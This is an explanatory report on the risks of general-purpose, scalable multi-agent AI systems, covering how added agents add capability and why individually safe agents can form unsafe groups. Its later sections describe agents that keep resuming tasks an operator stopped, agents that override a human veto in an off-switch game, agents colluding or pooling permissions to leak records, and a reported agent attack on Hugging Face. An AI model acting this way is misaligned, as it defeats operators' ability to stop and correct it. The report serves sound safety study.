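# Caution in developing general-purpose, scalable multi-agent AI systems

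## What these systems are and what the cautious view claims

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that affect one another. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. Programmers already use small teams of agents to write software, and at least one AI company has set thousands of agents to work on a single problem. Some AI researchers and commentators outside the field hold what this report calls the cautious view. They argue for extra caution in funding research on these systems and in releasing them when the systems can take on almost any task and grow by adding copies of agents, because they worry that such a system could contribute to a catastrophe. The opposing open-progress view is that open and fast development does more good than restraint and may also improve safety.

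### Agents, groups and principals

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, software turns such a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools the software provides, takes in the result, and plans again, whereas a chatbot that answers a question and stops has no such loop.

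Two agents form a multi-agent system once one can change what the other does or knows. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. A hundred unlinked agents running side by side become a multi-agent system if they are given a shared folder, even if no one meant them to cooperate. The agents can all be copies of one design, since each running copy has its own task history and behaves as a separate agent.

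An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Many multi-agent systems have only one principal. A company, for example, may split a job among several agents because the parts have to run at the same time, because the whole job is too complex for one agent, or because it wants a backup if one fails. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these teams with populations of agents that serve many principals. It gives the low-stakes example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if every diner had one, booking would stop working, even though each agent had done what its principal wanted.

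A team is easier to control than a population because its principal can inspect every agent and shut the whole system down. In a population, each organisation governs only its own agents, and Reid and colleagues stress that on the open internet no central authority governs the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals, describes most present-day cases as teams under one principal, with more complex populations beginning to appear.

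### General-purpose and scalable

A general-purpose system is one that people can use for a wide range of tasks without rebuilding it. A scalable system does more, or has a wider reach, when someone adds agents or computing power. Many familiar systems have only one of these properties.

A fleet of warehouse robots is a multi-agent system, often a large one, and its operator can buy more robots. But the robots only move goods, so a larger fleet just moves more parcels, and the worst accident still happens inside the warehouse. Hammond and colleagues use automated warehouses as their example of a tightly controlled setting that avoids the most severe multi-agent risks.

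A general chatbot, by contrast, can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract or explaining a theorem, but it works alone. Its provider may run millions of copies at once, but each copy serves its own user and cannot hand work to another, so the copies do not work together on a larger task.

A team of language-model agents can be both general-purpose and scalable. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes such a team in Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, where a lead agent hands out parts of a job to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel. With other tools, the same kind of agents could search legal records or probe a computer network. Enlarging the team takes little more than computing power. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running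 copies. A human organisation that wants another skilled worker has to find or train one. The best-known large case so far is from OpenAI, which announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (Understanding AI, October 2026).

Both properties come in degrees. An agent's abilities depend on its tools and permissions as well as its model, so a company can put a very general model inside a narrow system. Reid and colleagues found businesses doing this in mid-2026 with customer-facing agents, which process submitted documents or answer queries from a fixed handbook. The cautious view does not apply to such a system, at least while its limits hold.

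### What counts as an extreme risk

An extreme risk here means a risk of mass death, or of lasting loss of human control over AI or society. Any exact threshold is a convention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) offer one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds, in which the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The top grade of harm, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a permanent slide into authoritarian rule. Even assuming that governments and companies adopt practical safeguards, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 5% for each of the 24 kinds, including multi-agent risks.

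That number does not measure extreme risk as defined above, because financial losses alone can reach the survey's threshold. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading programs contributed to the fall. The market recovered most of the loss the same day, so this was not a lasting loss of control. The panel's estimate for extreme outcomes alone would presumably be lower. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

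### The argument in four premises

No single author sets out the whole cautious view. Put together from people who hold parts of it, it runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: Adding agents to a group adds capability.

Premise 2: Tests of single agents do not show that a group of them is safe.

Premise 3: Some failures of such groups could be extreme and irreversible.

Premise 4: Funding and release are points at which restraint can still act.

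Conclusion: General-purpose, scalable multi-agent systems need more caution, in funding and in release, than narrow systems or systems of fixed size.

The cautious view compares general-purpose, scalable systems with narrow or fixed-size ones, based on what testers can know about each. Engineers can test a narrow system on the one job it will do, and a fixed-size system at the size it will run. With a general-purpose, scalable system, users choose the task and the number of agents after testing ends.

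The claim about capability comes largely from enthusiasts who build these systems. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI researchers have called groups of agents a new "scaling law", meaning a dependable way to turn more computing power into better performance. Someone who doubted this could still want to limit the number of agents so that people can keep track of them. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and that no human or group of humans can follow what a larger number are doing.

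The most widely shared part of the argument is that single-agent tests are not enough. Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily make up a safe system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, spreading errors and information leaks as hazards that nobody can predict from tests of one agent. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) make the same point about alignment, the effort to have an agent pursue the aims that its developers and principal intend. They say that agents that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group. This is a modest claim about evidence. A group of safe agents may well be safe, but testing each agent alone does not establish that the group is.

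The claim that some failures could be extreme and irreversible matters far more to the cautious view, but its defenders make it much more tentatively. If people could undo every failure, developers could learn by trial and error, as they do with most software, and ordinary care would be enough. Hammond and colleagues mention that linked failures might eventually end in a "loss of control", but they focus on concrete examples at a more modest scale and state that most of the risks they describe had not yet emerged. Reid and colleagues' concerns include populations of agents that replicate or capture shared infrastructure. They also describe a smaller, more ordinary irreversible failure, in which an agent passes data to another organisation and its own organisation cannot take the data back. A lasting loss of human control would require much more than this, and the cautious view needs to explain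 how a group of agents could bring it about.

The cautious view also holds that restraint can still work, and some funding is already restricted. The Cooperative AI Foundation runs its $10 million fund with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, alone or together, unless it has a clear safety motivation. Hammond and colleagues think that restrictions on developing or deploying certain multi-agent systems could be useful, but leave open what the restrictions should contain and whether they are feasible. They add that open-source agents may be hard to control after release. Timing matters because, according to Reid and colleagues, monitoring and emergency brakes for whole populations of agents are easier to build while those populations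 are forming, and may be impossible to add later.

A person can accept part of this argument without accepting its conclusion. Reid and colleagues fully accept the point about testing, and in response they offer a set of controls from which each organisation chooses according to its own risks.

### A taxonomy of group failures

Multi-agent risk has had little attention compared with the risks of single systems. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 published documents that classify AI risks and found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks. Later authors tend to refer to the catalogue by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. Its 44 authors come from universities, research institutes and AI companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a note on the first page, authorship does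 not imply endorsement of every claim, so citing the catalogue as the agreed view of 44 experts would be a mistake.

The taxonomy begins with three failure modes. They differ in whether the agents share a goal and in whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents that have the same goal. To illustrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of an older OpenAI model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules have cars move to opposite sides of the road to give way to an ambulance. Both copies had the goal of clearing the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

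Conflict is failure to cooperate when goals differ. It includes fighting and any other outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Overfishing is a standard example. In a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

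Collusion is cooperation between agents whose makers wanted them to compete or act independently. The standard example is pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together, which they can do even if their owners never told them to.

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and better models will probably fail less often at some of the tasks. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating, but they do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals. More capable agents may achieve those goals more fully.

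Seven risk factors make these failures more likely:

- information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which leaves room for deception and failed bargains;
- network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable habits;
- destabilising dynamics: agents keep adapting to one another until a feedback loop runs away;
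- commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, while agents that can make them can also make believable threats;
- emergent agency: a group shows a goal or an ability that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security: attackers gain methods that need many agents, and an attack on one agent can spread to others.

The factors overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete. Emergent agency had the least support in 2025. It was the only factor for which Hammond and colleagues gave no case study, and they knew of no example among language-model agents that posed an obvious risk. They wrote this 17 months before the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

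### The open-progress view

Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, including wider access to AI, greater robustness and more evenly shared gains. People who hold the open-progress view treat these benefits as central. They favour publishing research and, often, open weights, which means releasing a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Other researchers also want progress but take no position on openness. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges the risks in the Hammond taxonomy but calls for deliberately training AI models to work with other agents, along with "thoughtful governance".

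People on each side hold a range of positions for different reasons. Among the cautious, Davenport would outlaw large swarms (a swarm is a large group of agents that coordinate mostly by themselves) but does not object to small groups under human supervision. Bariach and Law are more concerned with the environment where agents interact, and want as much investment in its rules and incentives as in the agents themselves. The other side is also divided, because openness and speed are separate aims. Someone may want open weights so that no single company controls the technology, without caring much how fast it advances. A company that wants to move quickly may keep its weights private.

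## How adding agents adds capability, and where it stops

The cautious view starts from the premise that adding agents to a group makes it more capable. This is true only for some tasks, and much of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from the extra computing power a team uses. Extra agents help most when a job splits into parts and a computer can check the results.

### Copying a trained model

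Once a developer has trained a model, the number of copies that can run at once is the available computing power divided by what one copy needs.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) does this division for one company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. It estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models were equivalent to 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and could do about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed roughly 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could process between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median estimate of 19 trillion.

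Estimating how many tokens equal one worker's daily output is much harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A full day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the number of workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the model can already do.

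The October estimate was based on OpenAI having the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Its total stock reached 1.7 million by the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. With the year-end figure and everything else unchanged, the same calculation gives about 11 million workers.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running a large open model. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept, that is enough to run between 14 million and 570 million copies of the model at once. The low end is the better guide for agents on long jobs, because a copy with a long task history takes up far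 more of a chip's capacity.

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold each year, while demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold. Anyone who wants a million agents for one project therefore has to outbid others who want the same chips.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same task and keep the best result. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one success is

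1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01, a single attempt nearly always fails, yet 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time.

The formula is easy to misuse because it treats every task as solvable. Suppose instead that the agent has no chance of solving half the tasks and p = 0.02 on each of the others. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each task solve only 43% of them, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%. A tester who knows only the 1% average cannot tell which case applies.

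Copies of one model are also less independent than the formula requires. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the project the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to build "something impressive", over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program and then ran into similar failures. If all the copies share a blind spot, further attempts will fail for the same reason as the first.

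More attempts also help only if someone can recognise which ones succeeded. A computer can check whether a program runs faster or a formal proof is valid, but no such check exists for a business plan. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 tasks with automatic scoring, including formal proofs, chip programming and an attack on a web browser. Each agent used a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, and worked for 12 hours. Even under these favourable conditions, 50 independent agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

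Their explanation is statistical. If the scores of single agents follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N scores is, for large N, about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The second term grows very slowly. It is about 1.5σ for 10 agents, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds less than the one before.

Giving one agent more time also has diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and reports that their results kept improving, but that past a certain point extra tokens helped more in separate new sessions than in the continuing one. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours used the same total agent time and gained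 5.4 points.

### Division of labour

Agents that communicate can do more than repeat one another's attempts. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this setup with its standard method, in which agents work alone on sections of code that someone has chosen in advance.

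With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. In the core code, where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Overall, the team found about ten flaws per million tokens against the independent agents' three, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code.

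Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. The two methods seem to complement each other. The team's members built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw without being assigned roles. Anthropic predicts that this kind of coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search, but the experiment does not establish this. The team could choose where to search and the independent agents could not, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results came from cooperation.

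The comparison by Wang and colleagues is cleaner, because agents had the same task and the same time whether they worked alone or in teams of ten with a shared forum and no manager. On a machine-learning task, a team averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1. Teams outscored the best of ten lone agents on eight of the 12 tasks. They helped most where lone agents nearly always failed. On one such task, putting the proof of a difficult theorem into a form that a computer can check, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

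Making the team bigger did not keep helping. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a single team of 100 agents did worse than one of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by between 8% and 30%. Large groups tend to settle on one approach, and using a single team also removes the chance to pick the best of several results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most economical team size for web development at about eight agents. Beyond that, each agent used more tokens, so total token use grew faster than the number of agents.

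### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of teams with single agents, tested one agent against four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same total computing budget for each. The teams differed in whether the agents could talk to one another and whether one of them coordinated the rest.

| Tasks | Change in success rate compared with one agent, worst to best team |
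|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The best and worst results in the table differ because of how the work is structured. To analyse a company, one agent can read its official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. This arrangement raised success from 35% to 63%. In the planning game, a single agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, and each step depends on the last. The team split this job into research, stock-taking and crafting, but only the crafting agent did anything necessary, and the others used up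 the budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents stopped improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This figure is a rough guide, because the statistical term behind it becomes much less certain once the analysis accounts for all 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks.

Communication was the main overhead. The number of reasoning steps grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled the steps. Kim and colleagues concluded that, on a fixed token budget, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. But their budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, and their largest teams had nine agents. The big projects of 2026 used billions of tokens, so we can infer little about them from this ceiling.

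However, a larger budget does not always help a team outperform a single agent. *PACE* (2026) examines why studies of teams disagree and reanalyses results on multi-step reasoning questions. Debating agents clearly beat a single agent only at 100 thinking tokens, a budget so small that answers were cut off. From 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, a single agent with the same budget did slightly better. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), teams did win at an equal budget, but by a small margin. The best results from debate were 1.3 percentage points higher than those from repeated attempts by one model, and the best results from combining several models' answers were 2.7 points higher.

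Most of these experiments used models not trained to work in teams. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one for that purpose. A chief agent could bring in up to eight specialists, and every agent received the same reward for the group's result. On a test of olympiad-style proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the group achieved about four fifths of the group's average gain across the paper's benchmarks, but took about three times as long. Putting two other models into the same organisation without this training lowered their scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

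Some of the early pessimism about teams of agents is out of date. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, identified 14 ways in which teams fail. Kim and colleagues, who built on that study, grouped these failures into badly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes and failures to check results. Agents still fail in these ways, but newer models do so less often.

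Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. With 80 agents, two of its older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, although for Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview this was largely because the agents kept to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, and all the models produced bad games.

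Another of Anthropic's tests measured what happens when information is split among agents. Each of four agents knew facts that the others did not, and the group had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, but for most models the groups were right only 17% to 36% of the time. Groups of the stronger Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. Better models evidently reduce this loss, but a group is still at a disadvantage compared with a single agent that has all the facts.

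### The large teams in mathematics

In 2026 two AI companies solved major mathematical problems with teams of agents much larger than those in most of these experiments. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

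At Epoch AI's 2025 exchange rate between tokens and human work, 130 billion tokens correspond to between 16,000 and 160,000 working days. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from software tasks and an older model. The agents sent only about one message for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests that they spent most of their effort on the mathematics.

The result can't be credited to the number of agents alone. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and staff switched to a further-trained version partway through. Staff also steered the search. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, including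 to the group that found the proof. OpenAI gives no comparison with a single agent or a group of 100 under the same conditions, so it is unknown how many of the 10,000 agents the proof needed.

A second project used a smaller team of agents to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which has had a proof since 1995. No one had put the whole proof into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents did so in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The finished proof has 13 million lines of code and uses about 29,500 smaller theorems. People occasionally told the agents what to do first but wrote none of the mathematics.

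Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me helped by keeping a map of every theorem and the theorems it depended on. An agent could pick a theorem from the map that others needed and prove it, and another agent could then use the theorem without reading the proof. Agents also usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

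Formal mathematics suits large teams unusually well. A theorem's statement specifies exactly what other agents may rely on, so they have little to discuss. Lean, the software that checked the proofs in both projects, rejects invalid steps, which keeps one agent's faulty proof from spreading into the others' work. Few other jobs have these advantages. Companies and governments mostly deal with problems where the parts affect one another and no program can certify the answer. The unplayable games may be a better guide to how large teams currently perform on such problems.

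### General ability from a network of narrower agents

So far the agents in a team have mostly been copies of one capable model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider a network of more limited agents with different skills. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, might first appear in such a network, even though no single agent in it is an AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI".

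Producing a financial report illustrates how adding agents can add capability. One agent takes the request and divides it up. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that, in this example, none of the four could have produced alone.

The reasons to expect such networks are mainly economic. The most advanced model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper agents that are good enough for the job. Shared communication standards already let agents find and use one another's skills. As more specialized agents join, the network can do more kinds of work without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a much better coordinating agent. It would come later if businesses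 find agents costly to adopt, because the network would then stay sparse.

Nobody could detect a patchwork AGI by testing one model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks whose members routinely solve problems together that none of them can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

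This remains a hypothesis about future networks, and the experiments support only parts of it. In the financial tests by Kim and colleagues, a coordinated team succeeded nearly twice as often as one agent, but the single agent could already do about a third of the tasks, so the team made an existing ability more reliable. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in a coordinated team, it did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than a team made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams without a coordinator gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger member. These teams combined strong and weak models rather than true specialists, so the results do not rule out the hypothesis. But the large successes of 2026 came from copies of one very capable general model, and as such models improve, there are fewer missing abilities for a patchwork of agents to supply.

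### Scale as a risk beyond the strength of the model

The number of agents matters to the case for caution because it adds some risk that someone would miss by looking only at how strong the model is. Wang and colleagues compared teams of their 27-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.6-sol, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2026, and gave both sides the same amount of money. The teams won on four of eight tasks. Zarov and colleagues similarly point out that a model's size does not establish that a system is safe, because their organisation improved its results while the model stayed the same size.

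But extra agents only partly make up for a weaker model. Even a very large number of weak agents won't match a strong one if they all get stuck in the same place. In Anthropic's search for flaws, the coordinated group found 266 with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8. On the browser attack that Wang and colleagues used, scored from 0 to 16, a lone agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.4.

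Scale probably matters most for tasks that a model can do, but only rarely. If a dangerous task has a 1% chance of success per attempt, a tester who tries it ten times will see no success about 90% of the time, while someone who runs 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed. This works only if failed attempts have minor consequences and the person can recognise a success. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source software meets both conditions, because they can download the code, then search it and test each attack privately on their own machine. Repeated attempts to break into a live network are riskier, because each failure may alert its defenders.

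Zarov and colleagues are also concerned that if a group performs better as it grows, a more capable group pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to acquire more computing power. They did not observe such behavior, and no agent in their safety tests took control from humans.

The best-supported effect of adding agents is that work gets done faster. Even when one agent could eventually do everything a group does, the group may finish in a third of the time, as the Avalon-M1 groups did. When the task is harmful, that leaves people less time to notice what the agents are doing and stop them.

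## Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Speed is one reason why people may fail to stop a group of agents. Another is that the group can continue a task even if every agent stops when told to. Suppose ten agents share a list of tasks. Each agent drops its task at once when an operator tells it to stop, but also picks up any task that another agent has left unfinished, which is useful when agents sometimes crash. The operator sees one agent doing something harmful and stops it. A second agent then finds the unfinished task on the list and continues it. The operator stops that one too, but the first agent is now free and takes the task back, and this can go on indefinitely.

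Testing one agent would miss the problem, because an agent working alone has no other agent to take over from it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets stricter conditions for corrigibility, which means accepting human correction and shutdown. One condition is that any sub-agents or successors an agent builds must also respect shutdown commands. The ten agents meet even this condition, since none of them built the others and all stop when told.

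Once someone notices the problem, the operator can easily fix it by deleting the task from the list or stopping all ten agents at once. Ten separate stop orders would also be enough if each stop were permanent and nobody added new agents in the meantime. But all of these remedies require control over the whole group.

### When a property carries over

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a group has it whenever every member has it. "Never emails anyone outside the company" is compositional, because a group can only email outsiders if one of its members does. "Spends less than $100 a day" isn't compositional, because fifty agents that each stay under the limit can together spend nearly $5,000 a day.

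Agents can also combine their abilities to do harm that none of them could do alone. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything out of the company, while another can send email but can't open the records. If they can exchange messages, they can leak the records together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that safe components can form an unsafe system, using a similar example with only three capabilities, one of which depends on the other two. It concludes that checking components one at a time gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully engineers design each one.

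*Pandora's Toolbox* reaches a similar result in a different way. It defines an agent as unsafe if it ever calls a program from a list of dangerous ones, and constructs pairs of agents that are safe alone on every input but unsafe together. It also gives a limit on how long a tester would have to watch a group to be sure it is safe on a given input. For n agents, the limit is N^n steps, where N depends on bounds placed on the agents. If N were 1,000, testing one agent would take up to 1,000 steps, and testing three together would take up to a billion.

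Software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes how patches that each pass their own checks can interact to make a program unsafe, and how engineers have developed methods for testing combinations of patches.

These proofs show that a group of safe agents can be unsafe, but not how often this happens. Conversely, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that bad behaviour by individual agents does not always make the group behave badly. For example, a careless agent does little damage if another agent checks its work. Only experiments with actual agents can settle which effect is larger.

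### Accepting correction singly but not together

In the ten-agent example, the operator fails because the agents are helpful to one another. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes a different failure, in which each agent would let a human decide if it were alone, but not when another agent is present.

Their starting point is a model with a single agent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent is considering an action but does not know its true value to the human, u. It can act at once, wait for the human to approve or veto the action, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the human never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, because the human would block only harmful actions. But the human in the model does make mistakes, and approves an action of value u with probability

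e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A human with β close to zero almost always decides correctly, and one with a very large β is close to tossing a coin. The agent therefore has to weigh its own uncertainty against the human's errors. If its belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues prove that it prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if it expects more, and switches itself off if it expects less.

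In the two-agent example, each agent controls an advertising campaign, and one manager can veto either campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. For each combination of choices, the table gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

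| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so it accepts correction when alone, as does agent 2. But if agent 2 is on and waits, agent 1 does better by acting (0.41) than by waiting (0.39), because the manager might otherwise approve only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 prefers acting too (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable outcome, in which neither agent gains by changing its own choice, is that both launch their campaigns without asking, even though both expect more from waiting together.

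Both agents here give the firm's true profit equal weight and differ only in what they believe about it. Selfishness is therefore not the cause, and giving agents the same goal does not remove the problem.

The differences in this example are tiny, and both agents start very close to the threshold of 0.5. More generally, Agrawal and colleagues find that if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, willingness to wait carries over to the group, for any number of agents. Small departures from exact addition can break this result. Suppose that running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were alone, but if it expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55 and it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining values and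 regard them as the norm.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has two agents and one human, who knows the true values. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which stay fixed. Acting overrides the human's veto. Agrawal and colleagues think that communication or taking turns could reduce the failure or make it worse. Perhaps the most important assumption is that each agent defers only when it calculates that it will gain by deferring. The model does not cover an agent trained never to override an off switch, whatever it expects to gain.

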